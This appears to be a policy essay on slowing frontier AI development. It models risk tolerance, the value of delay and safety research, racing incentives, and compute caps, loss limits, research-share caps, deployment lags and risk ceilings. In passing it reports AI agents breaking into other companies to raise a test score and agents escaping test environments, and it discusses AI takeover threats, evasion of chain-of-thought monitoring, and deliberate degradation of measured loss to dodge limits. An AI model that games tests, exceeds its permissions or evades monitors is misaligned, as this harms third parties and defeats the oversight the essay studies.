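The figures in the table range from 69 percent to 0.04 percent, but not because of any disagreement about how dangerous AI is today. Bostrom leaves the second perspective for future work and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

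Bostrom's other adjustments matter less than this, but some are still large. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year lowers the limit from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Bostrom also allows for people valuing their first extra decades more than later ones, using a curvature of 0.26 from health research. That figure still seems to overstate people's willingness to gamble. Without discounting, it implies that someone with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying now and living another 103 years, a bet many people would refuse.

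### Objections and replies

Most of the people whom an AI launch would put at risk have had no say in it, unlike a patient who can refuse surgery. They would also disagree about how much risk to accept. Bostrom finds that the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a risk of 4 percent a year, and someone with twice the average only 0.8 percent. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

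The reply is that delay lacks unanimous consent too, since some people will die waiting for cures. Governments also license nuclear plants without asking every neighbour. These are good answers to anyone who demands that everybody agree, but they support letting public institutions decide, not company A. Even an elected government can consent only for its own citizens. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found general agreement among its 166 experts that neither companies nor governments should set the limits alone.

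Other critics reject any exchange of extinction risk for income. One reader, in a comment on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, argues that the model omits the real arguments against extinction and so makes risking it look far too attractive. Jones concedes part of this, acknowledging that the model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, even though the survivors in the latter case could rebuild and have children.

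But someone who refuses the exchange and cares only about survival can still accept some risk from AI, because humanity could also destroy itself without advanced AI. They can compare the two extinction risks, as in the last column of the table above. This comparison leaves out income and makes the acceptable risk much lower.

A numerical limit can also make a guess look like a measurement. If assessors put a run's risk somewhere between 0.05 and 0.8 percent, a limit of 0.1 percent implies a precision they don't have, and company A would press for the lower estimate. But vague wording is also a problem. IAPS points out that experts can easily disagree about whether a model causes a "significant increase" in risk, Anthropic's wording in 2023. A number at least makes it clear what they disagree about. IAPS recommends using written criteria alongside the numbers, since it may not be possible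 to estimate some risks, even subjectively.

### Turning a risk limit into a capability limit

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way around this problem in their 2024 paper *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm or on the probability of a given harm. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model's developer has to add safeguards or stop. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but it is easier to test whether a model has reached a capability threshold. They therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, and that these could guide decisions more directly if risk estimates became more reliable.

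Anterola and colleagues follow this approach in their cyber model. Suppose that public access to a capable AI adds 5,000 attacks on large companies a year, and that each successful attack costs $4 million on average. Every percentage point in the success rate adds $200 million of expected harm a year. If a regulator accepted at most $14 billion a year, the capability threshold would be a 70 percent success rate on the simulated attack. Company A's current model, at 60 percent, would stay below the threshold, but its planned model, at a predicted 80 percent, would cross it. The company would have to restrict access or add other safeguards before releasing the planned model.

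The uncertainty remains, but assessors can argue about it once, when they set the threshold, instead of before every release under commercial pressure. They would have to revise the threshold when defences improved or the model reached more people.

METR found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published company safety policies, and conditions for halting development in 8. But Anterola and colleagues find that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, so they often don't show how a threshold follows from an acceptable level of risk. For permanent loss of control, nobody has a formula like the one for cyberattacks. Assessors would have to judge which skills an AI needs to escape human control and set the threshold below that point. If they tolerated less risk, they would set it lower, but they couldn't calculate how much lower.

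## Deciding whether to continue, slow down or stop

Company A's planned run has an estimated risk of 0.77 percent under one of its two risk curves, well above its tolerance of 0.1 percent. That justifies delay only if delay would lower the risk. Researchers can use the extra time to make the next model safer, but waiting also prolongs the danger from models already in use. The company therefore needs to know how much safer a month of research would make the next model, and nobody has measured that.

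### When delay lowers the risk

Gan gives a simple test. Let A be the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead if development continues, m the rate per month at which safety research reduces it, and w the monthly hazard from existing models. A short delay lowers the total risk if

m × A > w.

In Gan's scenario, m is about 0.24 if a company puts all its compute into safety research. A month's delay would then lower the risk of company A's run, which is 0.77 percent, by 0.24 × 0.77, or about 0.18 percentage points. Suppose the new model would replace one with a state hazard of 0.02 percent a month (an invented figure). Keeping the old model for another month would add only 0.02 points of risk, so the company should wait. Under its other risk curve, the run's risk is only 0.057 percent and a month of research would lower it by 0.014 points, so waiting would slightly raise the total risk.

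Safety research lowers both sides of this inequality in the same proportion, so a delay that is worthwhile at first remains worthwhile. A company therefore can't use this test to decide when to resume. It has to decide based on whether the risk has fallen to a level it tolerates, whether further delay would forfeit too many benefits, or whether a rival would overtake it.

Early delay is usually better than late delay. At the start of Gan's scenario, the existing model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger comes later, so delay would reduce overall risk even if safety research were about 50 times less productive than Gan assumes. By month 16 of an 18-month takeoff, with the usual amount of safety research, the current model is so dangerous that pausing adds more risk than it removes.

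If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down adds state hazard for no benefit. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The delay also has to slow capabilities, and postponing one training run may barely do so. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project considers delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues. The group's model predicts that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

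### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

In Gan's model, a leading company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research throughout the takeoff. At full speed, 45 percent goes to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and total compute doubles every six months.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. Capability research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. Stronger models also speed up the research, making it ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same compute.

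In the hazard equation given earlier, the factor e^(−S) reduces both state and step hazard. Delay helps by giving the company time to build up S, its stock of safety knowledge. If s is the share of compute in safety research, S grows each month by

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)).

When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, the expression in brackets equals 1, and a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all compute into safety raises the expression only to 2.74, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. At that maximum rate, the company halves the hazard every 2.9 months.

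The most important number in the model, 0.086, rests on the AI Futures Project's guess that independent risk assessments and a government limit could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. To get the number, Gan chose to represent that policy as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, then worked out how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same reduction. The AI Futures Project doesn't currently favour the policy, and has since published a post called "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now".

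### What a risk ceiling requires

Suppose a regulator sets a risk ceiling and also promises that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a foreign rival would need to catch up. If developing a capability at full speed would take 18 months, the company has at most 30 months to develop it.

Gan's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The company therefore needs

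S = ln 57 ≈ 4.05,

or about 5.8 halvings. At the maximum rate this takes 17.2 months, which fits into the 30 months available.

The safety research no longer fits within 30 months if it is much less productive than Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the company would need more than 34 months even if it did only safety research. The lowest productivity that could satisfy both promises is 57 percent of the assumed value (17.2 ÷ 30). The regulator can't guarantee both promises unless it can rule out a lower productivity.

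The total risk can also be high even if the hazard never exceeds the ceiling. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. If the company developed at full speed until it reached the ceiling and only then slowed down, the risk would be 64.5 percent, not far below the original 75 percent.

### Learn first, then replay

In Gan's alternative, the company does most of its safety work before the danger rises. For the first 12 months, it puts all its compute into safety research and stops improving capabilities. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year later.

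By then, the company's compute has quadrupled, so capability research that would have needed half of its compute earlier now needs an eighth. That leaves seven eighths for safety research throughout the next 18 months, but customers receive nothing until month 30.

Under this policy, the company keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 percent, the company accumulates 1.96 units of safety knowledge in the first year and 2.78 during development, for a total of 4.74. It needs more than the 4.05 calculated above because advancing at full pace adds a step hazard as large as the state hazard.

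At the minimum productivity, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. At the higher, fitted productivity, the policy leaves a 2 percent risk. The 75 percent risk at full speed also assumes the fitted productivity, so comparing it with the 8 percent understates the policy's effect. Nobody knows whether any policy could meet both commitments if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted level.

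The next table gives the risk from different uses of the same 12-month delay, all at the fitted productivity:

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with no delay | 75 percent |
| Slow down only on reaching the ceiling | 64.5 percent |
| Pause development and give all compute to customers | 63 percent |
| Pause development and move its compute to safety research | 20 percent |
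| Give safety research 25 percent of compute and capability research 7.7 percent | 16 percent |
| Learn first, then replay | 2 percent |

A year's delay could therefore be almost worthless or extremely valuable, depending on its timing and on what the company does with its compute.

The 13 percent figure understates the cost. AI services grow so quickly in the scenario that about 93 percent of their five-year value comes after the first two years. Gan also assumes that a company's compute would keep doubling every six months through 30 months without income from customers, so investors or a government would have to pay for it. If the takeoff took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the cost would rise to 43 percent.

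A milder version is more realistic if the regulator is confident in the fitted productivity. The company spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The company still meets the ceiling, and customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year value, but the risk is 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

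A company can also increase its safety research without slowing down, by using compute that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking the compute from capability research. Slowing capability research gives researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it makes customers wait longer for better models.

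If the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth, the company could maintain a constant safety share of almost 15 percent instead of 5. If it does more of the extra safety research early on, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less pessimistic version of the scenario. None of the tested policies that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by more than one additional percentage point.

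For larger cuts in risk, what happens to the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff determines whether taking compute from research or from customers loses less service. If customers can use all of it, delaying the end of the takeoff deprives them of a lot of service, and taking compute from research removes about a quarter less hazard per unit of service lost than taking it from customers. If they can't use any of it, taking compute from research removes about a third more. The two options are equal when the customer share after the takeoff is 63.5 percent.

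The answer also depends on how the company already divides its compute. Anthropic's 2026 accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to purposes other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that at that share, capability research is the cheaper source of compute even if customers could later use all the compute.

### When companies race each other

The discussion so far has assumed that the company follows the rule. But a company with competitors has a reason to go faster than it would if all of them could slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three domestic companies competing for commercial leadership, where a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the value of all three.

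Each company accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. The minimum reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer earlier profits. The strength of the competition is κ, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's figures, the minimum is

3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083.

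If the companies chose a common speed to maximise their combined value, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction in risk of only 0.0025, about 33 times less than a racing company would require. A racing company requires more partly because it counts only the danger to itself, which is a third of the total harm that its speed does to the industry. It also hopes to take the prize from its rivals, while the industry as a whole gains nothing from a change of winner.

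| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| One almost stops, and the others respond | 0.06 percent at one, 35 percent at the others | Differs by company | 57 percent |
| Common limit, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Common limit, with no maximum delay | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

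If company A were one of the three and it alone almost stopped, risk would fall by about 27 percent as much as under a common rule. That is a small benefit for giving up the race, but it contradicts the claim that restraint by one company is pointless. Safety research stays at 5 percent of compute throughout the table, which is why a year's delay helps much less than in learn-then-replay.

Gan assumed that companies race, and chose the strength of the competition so that each company would put half its compute into capability research. The model shows what would happen if real companies raced this hard, but it can't show that they do. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent.

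Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed. If the audits led every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the risk would fall to 54 percent. The companies would respond to the lower danger by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, which would undo part of the benefit.

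### The case against stopping

Amodei supports slowing down but calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, thinks the benefits are too great to give up, and believes that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever believed otherwise. Apart from foreign competition, the main objections to a pause concern what would happen to chips, benefits and safety research while it lasted.

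Chips accumulate during a pause, so a company that paused for a year in Gan's scenario would have four times as much compute when it resumed. If it put half of that compute into capability research, it would finish the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. People would have less time to react, and the pause would delay the end of the takeoff by only five months.

A regulator can prevent this by limiting the restart as well as the pause. In learn-then-replay, the company resumes with an eighth of its compute in capability research, so it moves no faster than it originally would have. Gan finds that an early pause with an unrestricted restart lowers the risk by 4.7 points when safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends less time with the most dangerous models. But this result assumes that the total step hazard doesn't depend on speed. If an advance is more dangerous when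 it happens quickly, the faster restart could add risk.

**Slowing down or stopping makes people wait longer for the benefits.** Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth and abundance.

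The case for learn-then-replay is convincing when the risk at full speed is high. Suppose we value only five years of AI services, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. Learn-then-replay preserves 87 percent of their value and has a 92 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.87 × 0.92, or 80 percent of the total. Full speed is worse if its risk exceeds 20 percent. If its risk is only 10 percent, its expected value is 90 percent, which is more than learn-then-replay could offer even if it removed all danger. This comparison ignores the people a catastrophe would kill, which would favour delay, and the people who would die waiting for cures, which would favour speed.

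A pause also needn't take services away from existing customers. The policy in the table that leaves a 20 percent risk moves compute only from capability research. Customers keep their 45 percent share of a growing total, although they wait longer for better models.

**Safety research may need stronger models.** Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models (how reliably they follow human intentions) to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Lifland and colleagues also see value in advancing when it is safe, because capable AI systems can help with safety research.

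But Amodei now considers the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so by his own account this objection is now much weaker. Gan's calculations also suggest that waiting for better models would gain little. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time for a 12-month pause is then month 9, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. If only one of these two assumptions holds, an immediate pause is as good or almost as good as a later one.

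**The evidence is still unclear.** Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that AI research is moving towards full automation. It finds less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or create severe risks, so it recommends preparing first. This is reasonable if the takeoff is slow. But in Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a government that waited for unmistakable evidence could miss the period when a pause works best.

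### The estimate that would change the decision most

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making it very small would take "many years of slowdown", and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say that the group's Plan A involves roughly a decade of slower development. Much of this disagreement is about how productive safety research is.

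Gan's formula for a pause makes the difference visible. If a pause lasts d months and the company then follows its original path, the cumulative hazard becomes

A × e^(−m × d) + (w / m) × (1 − e^(−m × d)).

The first term is the remaining danger from development, and the second is the danger from existing models during the pause. The table applies this to a pause at the start of the takeoff, with all compute going to safety research. The full-speed risk is fixed at either 75 or 25 percent, and only the productivity of the research varies.

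| Productivity compared with Gan's figure | From 75 percent: risk after a 12-month pause | From 75 percent: pause needed to reach 10 percent | From 25 percent: risk after a 12-month pause | From 25 percent: pause needed to reach 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 9 percent | 11 months | 2 percent | 4 months |
| Half | 30 percent | 24 months | 7 percent | 9 months |
| A quarter | 51 percent | 51 months | 14 percent | 18 months |
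| A tenth | 66 percent | 19 years | 20 percent | 49 months |

The full-speed risk still matters, because a decision-maker who tolerated a 10 percent risk would need no pause if it were already below that level. But of two people who agree that the risk is 75 percent, one could want a pause of 11 months and the other a pause of 19 years. If research productivity were slightly below a tenth of Gan's figure, no pause would be long enough, because the risk from existing models alone would reach 10 percent before researchers finished their work.

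Company A could start to narrow the range by testing whether its safety methods reduce smaller failures. For example, it could count how often agents break out of test environments before and after adopting a new method, then repeat the comparison on a stronger model. The second comparison is essential because Gan assumes in the main results that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models improve. If half of that knowledge stops working by the end of the takeoff, the safety research productivity that learn-then-replay requires rises from 31 percent below the fitted figure to 7 percent above it. Even if a method works on both models, halving the number of escapes may not halve the chance of a catastrophe.

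If these tests suggested that productivity was near Gan's figure, company A would have a good case for slowing down for about a year and putting most of its compute into safety research. If productivity were a quarter of that figure, the same slowdown would leave the scenario's risk at about 51 percent, and the company would have to stop for much longer or find a safer way to build the model.

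## Choosing what to limit and checking that the limit is kept

If company A decides to slow down for a year, it needs a rule that its staff can follow and outsiders can check. No instrument measures the probability of a catastrophe, so most proposals limit something easier to observe. The table compares five kinds of limit. One, the deployment lag, is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model in its own AI research.

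| Limit | What it measures | Who would check it | How closely it tracks risk | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap per run | FLOP used in one training run | Inspectors with access to chips and records | Loosely, and less each year as methods improve | Better methods, or training disguised as customer service |
| Loss limit | Prediction error after pretraining | A third party with a shared test text | Reflects pretraining but misses reinforcement learning | Making the model predict some text badly on purpose |
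| Cap on research share | Share of a company's compute that goes into improving AI | Auditors with logs of every job | Limits the speed of progress, not the level it reaches | Mislabelling research or moving it to another firm |
| Deployment lag | Age of the models used in AI research | Auditors with logs of internal use | Limits how quickly AI can speed up its own development | Using models that the rule exempts |
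| Risk ceiling | Estimated probability of catastrophe | Independent risk assessors | Directly, if the estimates are right | Withholding evidence or choosing lenient assessors |

### Compute caps for single runs

Where David Dalrymple's proposal would have inspectors test large runs and pause them if necessary, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to prohibit such runs altogether. Its draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has two compute limits:

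| Training compute | Rule | Approximate cost at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The treaty's authorities must approve and monitor the run | $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out the run | None |

The costs are based on the chip prices and speeds in earlier sections. Company A used 10^26 FLOP to train its last model, 100 times as much compute as the treaty would allow.

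Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for such a low cap. First, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and a cap set too high could be disastrous. Second, several models close to the 2025 frontier needed only slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, since the treaty restricts only new training and research.

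The cap is about 120 times stricter than the one company A calculated for a risk of 0.1 percent with the danger threshold centred on 10^28 FLOP. But MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and if training became six times more efficient each year, better algorithms would use up that margin in two years and eight months. The draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms. Inspectors would find this ban much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, and would have to rely on sources such as interviews and whistleblowers.

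The compute cap is easier to enforce. The treaty would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 chips would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. A small group could therefore secretly carry out a run that should have had approval, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one.

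Inspectors at a monitored facility would have to distinguish training from inference, because a company could train a model while claiming to serve customers. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the checking, which would allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections.

### Loss limits

Pachocki proposed a limit on results instead of inputs. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

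A loss limit has an advantage over a compute cap because the regulator doesn't have to estimate algorithmic progress. If a company finds a better training method, its models' loss falls toward the limit even if its training runs are no larger.

However, the losses of different companies' models aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose the losses on all the tokens in a text add up to 700. Dividing by 1,000 tokens gives a loss of 0.70 per token, but dividing by 1,300 gives 0.54, although the predictions are equally good. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct. A regulator could test every company's models on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

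Kaplan has three objections to using loss as a limit, which oaoage summarises. Two are the weaknesses already described, that loss misses reinforcement learning and that developers can shift the figure. The third, more troubling, is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to improve a model. There is some reason to worry about training that rewards high scores, because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July to raise their score on a test. Lorica (2026) reports a further concern from Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

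Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and other companies.

A dishonest company could also raise its measured loss deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. A less obvious trick would be enough to defeat a limit. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68 and gives one token in 100 a probability of 50 percent. If the company trained it to give those tokens a probability of one in a million instead, the loss would rise by

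0.01 × (ln 1,000,000 − ln 2) ≈ 0.13.

The measured loss would be 0.81, which is well above Pachocki's range of 0.68–0.70, and the model would have lost almost nothing of value.

Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, and could briefly train the model to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would catch crude cheating, but they see harder cases in which nobody can tell whether a company is cheating. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train on a task other than predicting the next token.

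They also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. If methods kept improving sixfold a year during a six-month limit, the same compute would be about 2.4 times as effective when the limit ended. A company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. Nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Larsen and colleagues answer that the delay can still be worthwhile, and that a regulator could relax the limit gradually.

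They support even a simple loss limit, under which companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. But they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that can fully automate AI research. If so, the limit would leave the most important route open. It therefore seems weak on its own, though useful alongside other measures.

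### Caps on the research share of compute

A company improves its models through thousands of experiments as well as through its largest runs, so another approach is to limit all of this work together. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that auditors verify the figures, and that companies move compute away from capability research. These are their example figures:

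| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 percent | 19 percent |
| Serving customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Other research, such as safety | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

The remaining 1 or 2 percent is customer use that the company later trains on, which counts as capability work. In an accompanying blog post, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its successors. They think the delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

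Company A could still carry out its planned run under the cap. If the company has the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year. The research allowance is 15 percent of that, or 3.8 × 10^26. The run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would use about four fifths of the year's allowance, leaving little for the experiments that lead to the next model.

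Dean and Larsen describe four steps for checking the cap:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, including who started it, when it ran and how many chip-hours it used. Records of research jobs include the code and data, with links to any other jobs or AI agents that they started. Records of inference include the model and the number of tokens, and the text itself unless a customer has an agreement that the company will not keep it.
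2. **Classification.** AI systems and human reviewers decide which jobs count as capability research. The company converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its compute was idle.
3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the totals, its methods, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
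4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample would probably catch large-scale mislabelling but could miss small amounts. Projects that use more compute are more likely to appear in the sample. If a tenth of the compute labelled as other research really went into capabilities, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of revealing it. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. Both figures assume that an auditor would recognise capabilities work from the company's own description of it.

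Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of their scheme could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They are especially concerned that a company could do research on compute it rents elsewhere or label capability work as something else. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. If that means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reported using the 15 percent allowed by the cap could actually be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than allowed. If, as Gan assumes, research goes twice as fast with four times the compute, the extra compute would speed it up by about 18 percent. This error would weaken the cap but not make it useless.

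They also want false reports to carry a penalty. The disclosures could begin as part of the safety framework that California already requires, and later move into companies' financial reports, where a false statement would have more serious legal consequences.

The hardest part is defining capability research. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They reject this because companies should be able to spend compute on safety, and because serving customers lets more people share in the power of AI and learn what it can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. They would largely ignore activities that need little compute. This is sensible for an auditor with limited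 time, but it may miss important ideas that take very little compute to test.

In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues avoid having to judge whether research is really about safety. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. At most 5 percent would be left for secret work. A company would have little reason to put its best capability ideas into the public 25 percent, because its rivals could copy them. But if it did publish something useful for capabilities, everyone would benefit, including developers in countries with no limit.

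A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 15 percent of it would equal 66 percent of the starting total after about 13 months.

Some of the necessary reporting has begun. Along with its data on compute, Anthropic has published measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees AI agents. It plans to have its outside evaluators verify such figures.

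### Deployment lags

The danger of an intelligence explosion comes from using each new model to build the next. A deployment lag slows this cycle. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The wait would also give evaluators time to study the model before it could sabotage the training of its successor.

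In his second essay, Amodei outlines a federal law that would include a lag of this kind, which he calls a waiting period. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones.

Suppose company A finishes its new model on 1 January. It could start using the model in capability research on 15 January with the 14-day lag, around the beginning of April with a 90-day lag and in October with a nine-month lag. At the frontier's recent rate of improvement, 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's researchers would be working with a model about 0.5, 3.5 or 10.5 points behind the newest one, respectively.

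Lifland estimates how much the two shorter lags would delay two milestones:

| Lag | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland assumes that the longer lag starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is generous. The second milestone moves further than the first, probably because the lag slows progress more once AI does most of the research and work on each generation depends on using the previous one.

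In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that the 14-day offer is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, so six waits would delay that point by at most 84 days. Lifland estimates an even shorter delay, though for a different milestone, because research continues with older models during each wait. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do the same. His criticism of the length is fair. Lifland also thinks 14 days is far too short, but values the experiment because it lets a company practise the technique.

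To check a lag, auditors need to know which model each researcher and agent used for which task, so they could use the logs from Dean and Larsen's scheme here too. The rule must also define what counts as a new model. Anthropic's promise covers models that advance the frontier, but people could disagree about whether a series of small updates does that. A stricter rule would restart the lag whenever the company changed the model's parameters.

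In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on the share of compute used for research as equal to or slightly better than a deployment lag, and would combine the two if politics allowed. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag matters more in the long run, when AI does most of the research. They also consider a freeze, which would forbid companies from using models above a fixed capability level for AI research. Unlike a lag, which lets the permitted models improve every month, a freeze holds them at the same level until somebody changes the rule.

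### Risk ceilings

All of these limits are proxies for risk, and a company could keep to any of them while doing something dangerous. Lifland and colleagues thought the ideal regulation would be a ceiling on risk itself, such as their 1 percent a month, provided that governments could carry it out well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk.

A risk ceiling is attractive mainly because it gives companies a reason to choose safer training methods. If a company could use a method that was ten times less efficient but much safer, a cap on research compute would give it no reason to do so, since the safer method would use up more of its allowance. Under a risk ceiling, the safer method would let the company continue when the efficient one would not. The ceiling would also allow companies to advance when they had good evidence of safety.

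The ceiling might not stop company A's run. Under the company's less favourable risk curve, the run has a risk of 0.77 percent. Adding a month's state hazard of 0.05 percent brings the total to about 0.82 percent, which is below the ceiling but eight times the company's own tolerance.

The result of that calculation also depends heavily on the assessor, since the other curve puts the run's risk at 0.057 percent. Suppose five assessors estimate the monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 5 percent. If the company may choose its assessor, it will choose one of the first two and pass, but it will fail if the regulator uses the median of 1.5 percent. A ceiling therefore needs a rule about who appoints the assessors and how to combine their estimates, and that rule could matter more than the number in the law.

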